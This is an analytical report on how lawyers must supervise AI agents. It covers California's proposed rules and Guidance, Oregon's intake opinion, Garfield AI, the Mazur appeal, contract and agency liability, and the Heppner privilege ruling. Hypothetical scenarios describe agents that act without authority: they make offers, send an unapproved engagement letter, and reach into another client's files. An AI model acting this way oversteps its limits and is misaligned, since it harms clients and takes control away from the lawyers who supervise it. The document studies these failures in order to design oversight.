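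The committee changed three of the six comments between March and June. The March versions come from the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the June versions from its *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026).

| Rule | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Independently review and verify any output | Exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of the use, including inputs and outputs, and verify cited authorities |
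| 1.4, communication | Inform the client if the use of AI poses a significant risk or materially affects the work | Keep evaluating what the client needs to know |
| 1.6, confidentiality | Treat exposure to an AI tool as revealing information if it creates a material risk of improper use | The same, but for a substantial risk of improper access, retention or use, including by another user of the tool |

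None of the six June comments mentions agents, but two of the changes would help with them. The phrase "all aspects" covers the other client's lease that the agent opened while preparing the letter to the landlord. A lawyer who reads "output" is less likely to think of that lease than of the finished letter. The phrase about another user fits the shared drafting agent that worked for both Linden and Marlow, where the risk came from a colleague in the same firm. The change to rule 1.4 would weaken the guidance on agents. Under the March draft, a firm that handed a client's correspondence to an agent would probably have had to tell the client, but under the June draft it only has to keep under review whether to do so.

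### What the Guidance asks of lawyers who use agents

The State Bar of California's new *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives examples of agents' work that include revising pleadings over several rounds, preparing responses in discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and taking in new clients. Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, prepare and file pleadings or otherwise act for a client "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review". An agent that accepts the landlord's proposed rent is acting for the tenant, so it needs that supervision.

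The Guidance is stricter about courts. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let an AI system file documents, communicate with the court or make representations on her behalf. For other messages, she must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. Almost any email about a matter contains client information, so the natural reading is that a person must check each one before it goes. A firm might argue that a lawyer who approved the wording of a standard reminder has already reviewed it, but the Guidance doesn't settle that point.

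Lawyers also have to limit what an agent can reach. The Guidance warns that an agent with loosely controlled access to email, files and calendars may disclose information from one matter in another. Connectors that inherit all of a lawyer's permissions have this weakness. Lawyers must understand when an agent can act without prompting and which data it can use, and they can't rely on "generalized marketing assurances" about confidentiality. A vendor's statement that documents never leave its platform would be one such assurance.

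The more an agent can do alone, the more the lawyer must supervise it. She must also reassess the agent periodically, because suppliers update their models, and again before giving it a new kind of task. A firm that approved an agent for searching precedents can't assume that approval covers letters to opponents. Managers must set policies and provide training. A junior lawyer whose partner tells her to leave an agent running overnight must still judge for herself whether that complies with her duties.

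The billing advice also affects supervision. A firm may charge for the time a lawyer spends checking an agent's work, but not for the hours the agent saved. If the fee agreement says so, it may also pass on, at cost, the fee for using a specialised tool on one client's matter. A firm that bills by the hour will therefore earn less from work that moves to an agent, and much of what it can still charge for will be the checking. Clients may question a long review, which puts some pressure on the firm to keep it short.

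In a footnote, the committee treats supervising an agent as part of competence under rule 1.1, rather than as a duty under rule 5.3. California's rule 5.3 still refers to "assistants", unlike the American Bar Association's model rule. The duty to supervise therefore falls first on the lawyer who uses the agent. Partners also have a duty to set firm-wide policies.

### Which parts are binding

The Guidance is advice, although much of it uses the word "must". Mohebbi and Brewer describe it as a resource for lawyers while further rules are under consideration. To discipline a lawyer, the Bar would have to prove that she broke a rule or a statute, although it could point to the Guidance as evidence of what a competent lawyer should have known. The draft comments would carry more weight if the Supreme Court adopted them, but even then, under California's rule 1.0, they would help lawyers interpret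 the rules and would not themselves be a basis for discipline.

The rules behind the Guidance differ in how serious or frequent a lapse must be to violate them. Rule 1.1 forbids a lawyer to fail in competence "intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly". A lawyer who hastily approves one bad email may not have violated it, but one who turns off the approval step on all her matters probably has. The confidentiality statute has no such threshold. It requires a lawyer to preserve a client's secrets "at every peril" to herself, so a single leak through an agent could violate it. A client can also sue over one negligent mistake, whether or not the Bar takes action.

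The new statute, Senate Bill 574, will bind lawyers directly. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, reports that the statute bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI but lets them use it for assistance. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors, and must personally verify every citation in a court filing. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that this last duty covers citations from any source, including an associate or an old brief. An agent can help a lawyer catch bad citations, but its check won't satisfy her duty to verify them personally.

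The statute regulates generative AI in general, which would include an agent built on a language model. Its hardest word to interpret is "delegate". While the bill was still before the legislature, Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) asked what the word meant. Holland & Knight reads the statute as allowing AI to help with research, drafting and correspondence as long as the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgment. On this reading, an agent may draft the reply to the landlord but may not decide to accept the rent. Cases in between are unclear. For example, if the agent concedes the roof repairs in its draft and the lawyer approves the draft without noticing, she has formally made the decision without considering it.

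The statute's limits on entering confidential information into generative AI systems could matter even more to firms with connectors. These limits are probably narrower than the general prohibition in Carolino's summary, which, taken literally, would keep agents out of client files altogether. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, describes the July version of the bill as covering only systems without appropriate access restrictions, and Holland & Knight expects the enacted text to rule out some public consumer tools. A firm should still compare its agent's access settings with the statute before January.

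### The dispute over a "blind spot"

The most direct criticism of the draft comments is *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (Stephens, 2026). Stephens, director of legal solutions at Steno, which sells services to litigators, argues that the committee left agents out by design and that duties written for tools with a single output don't fit them. If a lawyer has to verify only the final document, she may miss earlier errors that the agent never showed her, but if she has to verify every step, she ends up redoing the work and gains nothing from the agent. Stephens also asks who the supervising lawyer is when an agent runs overnight, and what counts as adequate supervision of software that works faster than people.

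The dilemma is real, because in the lease example a lawyer who checks only the email will accept a deadline that the agent took from the wrong draft. But Stephens published on 2 July and quoted the March wording, which the committee had replaced three weeks earlier. The June draft requires lawyers to review more than the output, which addresses the problem of missed errors. However, its phrase "all aspects" makes Stephens's other concern more serious, because it can be read as requiring a step-by-step audit.

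As one remedy, Stephens suggests an exception for agents under which thoroughly verifying the final output would be enough. This would restore the weakness the article identifies, because a lawyer could comply fully by reading every line of the reply to the landlord, even if the agent had taken the rent figure from another client's file.

Stephens also predicts that national firms will adopt California's standard everywhere, because one set of tools is cheaper to run than fifty, or that lawyers will ignore rules they find unworkable. Both predictions are plausible, but there is no evidence yet for either because the comments are not in force.

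The committee holds that AI raises no issue that existing duties can't handle. Its best argument is that these duties attach to the lawyer, so she can't escape them by calling a product something else. A rule written for agents would have to define them, and there is no agreed definition. Suppliers could design around any definition the Bar chose, and it might be out of date before the Supreme Court adopted it. The committee hasn't ruled out further changes. Mohebbi and Brewer accept that amendments beyond the comments may become necessary as the technology develops.

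This is persuasive about who is responsible, but hardly anyone disputes that. It is less helpful to a partner who has to decide which of an agent's actions should wait for human review. The Guidance offers some help with that decision, but only the comments would appear alongside the rules that lawyers consult.

Morris, a lawyer at Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani who wrote in a personal capacity, starts from this practical difficulty. Morris supports the June draft but asks the committee to replace "all aspects" with "material aspects" and to say that review should be proportionate to risk. The amount of review would depend on factors such as how independently the system works, what it can access, whether its sources can be traced, whether anyone outside will rely on the result, and how bad an error would be. Checking a document's formatting would need little review, but a letter that an agent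 sends to an opponent would need a lot.

Morris would add examples of reasonable controls on agents to the comments on supervision. These controls include defined limits on what the agent may do, approved data sources, and a person's approval before important messages to outsiders, filings, advice or irreversible actions. An individual lawyer could rely on a tool the firm had approved unless she saw warning signs, while managers would be accountable for choosing, configuring and monitoring it. That division makes sense because an associate can't inspect a vendor's access settings and shouldn't have to.

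The word "material" is the weak point in this proposal. Somebody has to decide which steps are material before the agent takes them, and a damaging step may look trivial. For example, opening a file called "Warehouse lease" looks minor, but if the agent opens the wrong version, the tenant may lose the right to renew.

Midpage, which sells AI legal research software, supported the rulemaking in its *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) and asked for technology-neutral wording in the comment on candor. The company has a commercial reason to prefer rules that don't single out AI, but its request is sound for citations, because an invented case misleads a judge just as badly if an associate copied it from an old brief. The case for neutral wording is weaker for supervision, because an associate can explain afterwards why she opened a file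 and an AI agent may not be able to.

The committee could address most of these objections without mentioning agents, by adding a comment that lists the actions that need a lawyer's prior approval. The comment would apply to any product that can take those actions.

### How other regulators approach agents

The Florida Bar has proposed firmer limits than California. Under its draft advisory opinion, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgment. The draft also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program. Robert reports that an ethics committee of the Bar's governors will vote on the draft in the second week of December, with a final vote probably following in the spring.

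A ban on named activities is easier to follow than a duty of meaningful supervision, and a firm can build it into its software. But it offers no guidance on work that isn't on the list. For example, filing a draft takes no legal judgment, but filing it to the wrong matter can breach an information barrier.

By contrast, the Alabama State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-01 rests on the view that AI creates no new duties. According to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*, the opinion encourages lawyers to use AI and cautions them to be open with clients about it so that they don't inflate their bills. An Alabama firm therefore has the same responsibility for an agent as a California firm, but has to work out the specific controls itself.

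In England and Wales, the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, advised them in May 2026 to treat agents with "absolute caution". The phrase shows how worried the board is, but a barrister who wants to know whether an agent may update her diary would have to decide for herself, and the cautious answer would be no. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and most law firms, followed with a warning notice in August. A warning notice is not a rule, but it has more force than general advice because the authority can consider it when deciding whether to discipline someone.

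California's Guidance is more useful than a general warning because it ties oversight to what the agent can access and do. However, it does not define "meaningful", and a firm can define the term in several ways.

### Four ways to supervise the lease reply

A lawyer can approve each of an agent's steps, approve a plan before it starts, review the finished work, or check a sample of its work after letting it run. Each method catches different mistakes in the reply to the landlord.

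| Mistake | Approving each step | Approving a plan | Reviewing the result before it goes out | Sampling later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an early draft of the lease | Caught if the request shows the version | Missed, unless the plan names the exact document | Caught only if she opens the signed lease | Perhaps caught, if before the deadline |
| Takes a rent figure from another client's file | Caught | Prevented if the plan limits the agent to one matter | Missed, unless she reads the log of opened files | Perhaps caught, after the breach |
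| Calculates the wrong deadline | Caught if she works it out herself | Missed | Caught if she works it out herself | Perhaps caught, if before the deadline |
| Makes an offer without authority | Caught | Prevented if the plan stops before sending | Caught | Too late |

Approving each step looks the strongest, and it most closely matches the Guidance's statement that lawyers are responsible for approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". But the table assumes that the lawyer reads every request carefully. The Guidance warns that generative AI may encourage too much trust because it sounds confident. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Neither the Guidance nor Stephens gives figures on how many of an agent's errors lawyers catch, so a firm would need to measure this itself.

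Counting approvals won't show whether a lawyer is reviewing an agent's requests carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks a lawyer for 100 approvals a day and one of the requests is wrong. If she takes two minutes over each, she spends more than three hours a day on approvals. If she approves them all without reading, she saves that time and is still right 99 times out of 100. The firm's records would show an approval rate of 100% for the careless lawyer and 99% for one who made no mistakes, a difference too small to tell them apart from a day's figures.

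A better test is to plant mistakes. The firm could slip 20 wrong requests into a dummy matter over several weeks, such as an email with the wrong attachment or a search in a matter unrelated to the task, and count how many the lawyer refuses. If she refuses only 12, the approval step is stopping little more than half of the errors it should catch. Even if she refused all 20, the firm could be 95% confident only that she misses fewer than about one in seven. She might also be more careful than usual if she suspected a test. Still, the result would be direct evidence of how well the control works, which a policy document can't provide.

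When an agent requests a lawyer's approval, the information in the request matters as much as her attention. She can't judge a request that says only "send email". She needs to see the recipient, the full text and the attachments. For a deadline taken from a lease, she needs the relevant clause and a link to the signed lease. A careful check might take a minute with this information but half an hour without it.

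Approving a plan requires her attention only once, when she is most likely to give it. She might see that the agent intends to search the whole firm for comparable rents and limit the search to the tenant's own matter. But a plan in ordinary language restrains the agent only as far as the model follows it, so the software has to enforce it, as in the Google design that limits an agent to permitted sequences of tool calls. A plan also can't show what the agent will find. She could reasonably approve the step "Open the signed lease" and the agent could still open the wrong document.

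Lawyers already review an associate's finished work, and the same kind of review suits an agent's memo or draft contract, but it misses problems that don't show in the text. A lawyer can improve the review with little extra effort by also checking the log of files the agent opened. An unfamiliar client's name in the log would reveal within seconds that the rent figure came from another client's file.

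Sampling costs the least, but it can't prevent errors in the tasks it covers because lawyers check them after they are done. Firms can also easily overestimate how much it catches. Suppose a firm's agents complete 2,000 tasks in a month, 20 of them faulty, and a lawyer checks 100 at random. She would find one faulty task on average, but more than a third of the time she would find none, and the firm might conclude that there were no problems. Sampling suits work that is easy to correct, such as naming and sorting documents. Over several months, it can also show whether errors are becoming more common after an update.

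A firm will need to combine forms of supervision. For the lease, the lawyer could approve a plan that confines the agent to one matter, let it search and draft without interruption, then check the draft against the signed lease and approve the email herself. She would then make two decisions that deserve her full attention instead of dozens of minor ones. This would also fit the Guidance if "meaningful" refers to the quality of her judgment rather than how often she is asked for it.

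Morris's test requires approval before external or irreversible actions. It covers most of this arrangement but not the calendar entry, which stays inside the firm and which anyone can quickly change. Yet if the date is wrong, the tenant can lose its option to renew, and correcting the entry afterward won't restore that option. A firm should therefore also require approval for internal records that other people will rely on without checking, starting with deadlines.

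## Agents that deal with clients and courts: Oregon's opinion and Garfield AI

A lawyer who gets an odd email from another firm's agent can phone the firm to query it, but a member of the public who writes to a firm's website has less reason to doubt the reply. In February 2026 the Oregon State Bar's governors approved an ethics opinion on agents that deal with prospective clients. England's regulator had already gone further in May 2025, when it authorised Garfield AI, a law firm whose service is an AI system that takes clients through court claims.

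### An engagement letter that no lawyer sent

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-208, allows lawyers to use chatbots and agents for marketing and client intake if they take certain precautions. Its main example is an agent given the goal "engage a person to become a client". This agent might create other agents to gather the person's details, draft an engagement letter (the document in which a firm agrees to act) and update the firm's client records. One of these agents may then send the letter without the lawyer's approval if it determines that doing so would serve the goal.

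Suppose the firm that represents the warehouse tenant is in Oregon and runs such an agent on its website. Late on a Friday, a warehouse manager tells the agent that her employer dismissed her after she complained about a leaking roof. The agent asks what happened and emails her a letter that states the firm's name and fee and has a space for her signature. She signs it and stops looking for a lawyer.

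She may be a client even though nobody at the firm decided to represent her. Under the Oregon Supreme Court's 1990 decision *In re Weidner*, a lawyer-client relationship depends on the client's reasonable belief that it exists. There must be objective facts that would lead a reasonable person to rely on the lawyer. An engagement letter from the firm is strong evidence, and the Bar thinks a chatbot that merely sounds like a lawyer could also create the belief. If she is a client, the firm owes her competence, diligence and communication, and she could sue if the deadline for her claim passed before anyone noticed her.

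Her employer is the warehouse tenant, so the firm might now have clients on both sides of one dispute. Even if she never signs, Oregon's rule 1.18 protects her as a prospective client. If she has told the agent which colleagues would support her and the lowest settlement she would accept, that is probably "disqualifying information", which would prevent the firm from representing the tenant against her in that dispute or a substantially related one. One exception applies if the lawyer took reasonable measures to avoid hearing more than was needed to decide whether to take the case, and the firm then keeps that lawyer off the matter. An agent that invites people to tell their whole story, and saves it where the whole firm can read it, makes both conditions hard to meet.

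The Bar recommends clear disclaimers on the website and in the chatbot. The system should automatically notify a responsible lawyer, who promptly reads what the chatbot wrote and decides whether it created a lawyer-client relationship or other duties. Trained staff can also do this review. The lawyer then either proceeds with the case or tells the person that the firm will not act. The firm should also promptly enter the person in its conflict records. A lawyer should interview the person before taking the case, partly because a chatbot may not notice that someone is too distressed to choose a lawyer sensibly. A lawyer should also approve actions the agent would otherwise take by itself, such as sending a letter or text.

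Only this last safeguard would have stopped the engagement letter, and the Bar describes it as "prudent" rather than compulsory. A disclaimer that no relationship exists would carry little weight beside a letter offering one. The conflict entry comes too late to stop the agent from receiving the manager's account. A firm could instead have the agent first ask for the names of the people and companies involved, check them against the firm's records and end the conversation if one matches. The closing message would have to be neutral, since "we act for your employer" could reveal confidential information.

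*New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, observes that the Oregon opinion applies rule 5.3 to the company providing the chatbot and does not treat the agent itself as an assistant. A firm that builds its own agent has no such company to supervise, but it should still follow the Oregon Bar's advice about approving actions, which is based on the same rule. The post also notes that the opinion does not cover contract and consumer law, which would matter if the agent quoted the manager a fee that the firm never charges.

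### What Garfield AI does

Garfield AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process in England and Wales. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) described it as the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services. Its cheapest product is a £2 "polite chaser" letter, according to the Law Society Gazette. Its founder, the solicitor Philip Young, told the Gazette the system could do everything in a small debt claim except argue it orally in court.

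According to the SRA's statement, the system cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. The SRA does not consider Garfield autonomous, because the client has to approve each step before the system takes it. Before authorisation, the SRA sought assurances about how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The firm also planned closer oversight of claims during its launch. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's standards and responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. Legal Era reports that Garfield's website rules out advice on the merits of a case.

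Chambers' *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* describes a platform that generates routine work autonomously while qualified lawyers oversee the output. This is consistent with the SRA's account if Garfield drafts alone but waits for approval before it acts. That would make Garfield closer to an assistant than the agent that answered the landlord was.

A client's approval is a weak check on legal quality. A builder can decide whether to sue a customer, but he may not notice that the particulars of claim, which set out the facts and legal basis of the case, omit something the judge will need. The solicitor has to catch that. In the autumn 2025 Legal Futures article *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, Young said that a qualified solicitor, at the time Young himself, checked each document before it went out. He planned to recruit more solicitors if the volume became too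 great, and to add automated checks to the human ones.

The same article reports a test from a television documentary in which Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared the court documents for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours, at a cost of £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had prepared which documents, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, and thought a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. This was one solicitor's opinion of one case. A client owed £4,500 might still choose Garfield's less detailed documents because they cost a ninth as much.

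Garfield has since won its first trial, which the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* reported in June 2026. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, the client, a freelance consultant, used the system to pursue £7,000 in unpaid fees. The system produced the letter before the claim, the particulars, a response to the defendant's counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. Young found candidates to argue the case, the client chose a barrister, and Garfield instructed him. After a three-hour hearing, the judge awarded the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

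The win shows that a contested case can be won with Garfield's documents, but the barrister argued it and, as the Law Society Gazette notes, the court has not published its judgment. The company reports more than 600 claims started and over £500,000 recovered or resolved in just over a year, or roughly £800 for each claim started. The figures don't include how many claims failed or how often a solicitor had to correct a document, which another firm would need to know before copying the model.

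Laight and Laver (2026), in *AI in the dock*, describe a person without a lawyer who relied extensively on another AI platform, Grapple Law. A County Court struck out the person's claim for failure to comply with its procedural rules. The defence suspected fraud, so the case is poor evidence about the platform's quality. It does show that the litigant bears the immediate consequence when no solicitor is conducting the case.

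### Mazur and the English limits on litigation

In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the "conduct of litigation" for authorised people and firms. The term covers issuing a claim, prosecuting or defending it, and formal steps such as serving documents on the other side. An unauthorised person who does this work commits a crime, unless they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were breaking the law.

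The Mazur case arose from a law firm's claim against Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, which an unauthorised employee had handled under a solicitor's supervision. In 2025 a High Court judge held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The decision threatened the many firms that rely on such staff for routine claims, and lawyers soon asked what it meant for software. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, considered it unresolved whether AI could lawfully make key decisions in a case, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI*. Young argued that Garfield's software is not a "person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation.

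On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision. Its judgment in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026) distinguishes doing a task from carrying on the conduct of litigation, which means directing, controlling and taking responsibility for the task. Unauthorised staff may therefore do any of the work on behalf of an authorised individual who keeps that responsibility. For some work, that individual will need to approve each step in advance. For routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample of the results may be enough. This remains the law, and the SRA rewrote its guidance in June to match.

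The court was considering human staff, so its reasoning applies to agents only by analogy. By that analogy, a solicitor who directs and controls an agent is the one conducting the litigation. This supports Garfield's model better than Young's argument about the word "person" does. If Young's argument were enough, a company with no solicitors could let software run lawsuits for the public and nobody would count as conducting them. A court would more likely ask which person or company had taken responsibility for the steps.

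A business that sells software for handling court claims directly to the public could be committing a criminal offence. The Court of Appeal confirmed that people representing themselves cannot delegate the conduct of their case to an unauthorised helper. Such a helper may do mechanical work, such as delivering a letter, but commits an offence by taking responsibility for serving a claim. An agent that decides when and how to serve a claim goes beyond mechanical work.

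A solicitor's name on the file would not be enough to make the arrangement lawful. Lady Justice Andrews, one of the three appeal judges, wrote that the question is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". During the appeal, the legal executives' institute accepted that a solicitor who took a year's sabbatical would no longer be responsible for work done in her absence, though one on a week's holiday could be. An agent can keep issuing claims during either absence, so a firm should be able to show when a solicitor last reviewed the agent's work and what she changed.

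Debt collection is the most promising area for lighter checks. The SRA told the court that staff could start simple debt claims without a solicitor seeing each one first, if they followed rigorous systems, including flow charts that set out what to do and when to ask for help. An agent resembles that arrangement if it follows a fixed sequence and refers anything unusual to a solicitor, but not if it chooses its own steps, because then the solicitor has not decided in advance what it will do.

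Sampling must also be a genuine check on the work. The SRA's *Effective supervision* advises supervisors who sample routine work to include items that the supervisee did not ask them to look at, and expects firms to record why they chose their supervision arrangements. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes one example of failure, in which a solicitor with her own caseload supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work every few months. An agent could easily produce more work than ten paralegals. The SRA's guidance also expects supervisor and supervisee to discuss the work directly, which has no obvious equivalent for software. The law firm RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) urges debt-collection firms with many unqualified staff for each solicitor to review their operating models as a priority.

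Whether an agent is conducting litigation does not depend on how much harm it could do. The Court of Appeal listed work that is unlikely to count, including legal advice, gathering evidence and letters to the opposing party. An agent could therefore send the other side a damaging admission without conducting litigation under the Act, but it would be conducting litigation if it served a flawless claim form. High Court judges have disagreed about whether preparing a witness statement counts, so that question is still unsettled. California draws a different line. Its guidance is that lawyers should not let an AI system file documents by itself, however routine the case.

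### Whether the agent's act creates a contract

Contract law and agency law, not the rules about who may conduct litigation, determine whether the landlord can hold the tenant to a rent that appeared in an AI agent's email. In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. A human agent can bind her principal if she has actual authority, because the principal agreed to the act, or apparent authority, because the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that she had permission.

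Software does not fit this definition. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law that courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, incapable of being an agent or a principal. On this view, the email to the landlord is the firm's own act, even if the software malfunctioned in a way nobody foresaw.

The firm is itself the tenant's agent, so the landlord must still show that the firm had authority. In most US states, hiring a lawyer does not by itself give her apparent authority to settle a client's claim, and a court might treat a new lease the same way. The landlord's case would be stronger if the tenant had told it in writing that the firm would agree on the rent. If the firm had no authority, the tenant would not be bound by the deal, but the landlord might be able to sue the firm. Someone who purports to contract for another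 person usually implicitly promises that she has authority to do so, and the firm would have broken that promise.

Under contract statutes, the firm cannot rely on the fact that no lawyer read the email. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person's review, and provides that such a program can form a contract with a person or another program. The drafters anticipated software that learns and acts autonomously, and their comments left courts free to extend the definition to it. The federal E-SIGN Act takes a similar approach, but only where the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

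For the warehouse manager in Oregon, this means the engagement letter could be a contract even though no lawyer saw it. The statutes do not decide whether she reasonably relied on it. The 1999 model law lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with an electronic agent, but gives no matching right to a firm whose agent makes the mistake. The firm would have to rely on ordinary contract law, which may help if the other side must have known of the error. For example, a tenant could hardly enforce an agreement to rent the warehouse for a dollar a year if the figure was plainly a mistake.

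In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind other courts, but a law firm whose intake agent misquoted a fee would struggle to explain why the same reasoning should not apply.

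### Who answers when the agent causes a loss

California has barred the defense that Air Canada tried. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The statute does not make them automatically liable. Suppose the tenant loses its right to renew because the agent entered the wrong deadline. In a California court, the firm could not argue that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that the tenant would not have renewed anyway, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that the software's supplier shared the blame. The tenant would also have to prove the ordinary elements of its claim, including that the firm was less careful than a reasonable lawyer would have been.

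In England, a firm also answers to the court for work it delegates. The Court of Appeal cited an earlier ruling that a solicitor formally acting in a case is liable for the acts and omissions of anyone to whom she delegates part of it. That ruling concerned people, but a judge is unlikely to hold a solicitor less responsible for a tool she chose. The SRA's *Agentic AI in legal services* likewise states that, for regulatory purposes, using AI does not transfer responsibility and authorised individuals remain accountable.

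A firm could also face a claim for refusing to use AI. Rose (2026) reports in *Law Society* that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, raised this possibility in July. The Law Society replied in October that liability would depend on whether a comparable, reasonable professional should have used AI in that context. Neither the Law Society nor the SRA has guidance requiring solicitors to use AI in any situation. For now, a firm is much more likely to face a claim over an agent it used carelessly.

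Scholars disagree about whether agency law should govern such claims. Lior's 2020 article, one of the works that Raji and Bashir reviewed, supports an analogy with respondeat superior, the rule that makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit at work. The analogy is appealing because the firm chooses the agent, profits from its work and can limit what it does. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), however, points out that AI agents have no legal personality and that it is hard to hold a human vicariously liable for what they do autonomously. Vicarious liability ordinarily requires a wrong by the employee, and a program cannot owe a duty or be careless in the legal sense.

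Riedl and Desai take a middle position in their 2025 article on AI agents and the law, which is also in Raji and Bashir's review. They find useful parallels between computer science and agency law, since a lawyer's instructions to an associate and a user's instructions to a program both leave gaps that the recipient has to fill. But they argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to two central concerns of agency law, loyalty and the outsiders who deal with an agent. The agent that emailed the warehouse manager illustrates both problems, because it pursued its goal without accounting for the firm's duty to an existing client or what the manager would reasonably believe.

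The disagreement would matter most if the firm had been careful. Suppose it tested the agent thoroughly and a lawyer followed a sensible review procedure, yet the agent still entered the wrong deadline. If the agent is only an instrument, the tenant has to show that someone was careless in selecting, configuring or checking it. If the agent is treated like an employee, the tenant would need to show only that its work fell below the standard expected of a person doing the same job, and the firm would be liable despite its precautions. A court could avoid choosing between these views by holding that a lawyer who misses a client's deadline has been negligent herself, whatever tool she used to record it.

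## Privilege and the records an agent leaves: United States v. Heppner

A firm accused of using an agent carelessly will want records that show what the agent did and who checked it. An opponent in a client's lawsuit may demand the same records, and two legal protections largely determine whether the firm can refuse.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It belongs to the client, and showing the communication to an outsider usually ends the privilege.

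American courts separately protect work product, which is material prepared in anticipation of litigation. An opponent who badly needs it and can't get an equivalent elsewhere can sometimes obtain it, though courts almost never order disclosure of a lawyer's own opinions and strategy. This protection is harder to lose than privilege, because generally only disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach an adversary, waives it.

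### What Heppner typed into Claude

In November 2025 the FBI arrested Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. He had written them after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. His prompts included information from his lawyers, and he had used Claude to produce reports on possible defence arguments. He later shared the contents with his lawyers, who had not told him to use Claude.

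In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read documents recording Heppner's exchanges with Claude. He gave three reasons for refusing attorney-client privilege. First, Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege requires a trusting relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, because Claude's users accepted a privacy policy that allowed Anthropic to train on their inputs and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice. Rakoff found the third a closer question because Heppner said he was preparing to talk to his lawyers, but the lawyers had not directed the work and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

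Sharing the documents with the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff added in a footnote that Heppner had waived any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude. For a law firm, the footnote may be the most worrying part of the ruling, because much of what the firm's agent reads is already privileged.

The work-product claim failed because no lawyer had prepared the documents or asked for them. They also did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time, although they influenced it later.

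Rakoff wrote that if a lawyer had directed the work, Claude "might arguably be said" to have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, which could have changed the result. He cited *Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended privilege to an accountant assisting a lawyer. Those facts were not before him, and a lawyer's direction would resolve only some of his objections. A lawyer who directed a client to a tool with the same privacy policy would still have to show that the exchange was confidential. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions the ruling left open, including a lawyer's own use of AI and the use of non-public tools.

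Commentators disagree about the ruling. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and ask whether a defendant who needed an AI translator would also lose privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result, arguing that generative AI is more than an instrument because users converse with it.

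### Rulings that protected AI conversations

On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) in Michigan reached the opposite result in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He refused to order a plaintiff who was representing herself to hand over her ChatGPT material. He called AI programs "tools, not persons" and held that using one did not disclose her work to an adversary. The defendants had also filed their request too late, so he could have refused it on that ground alone.

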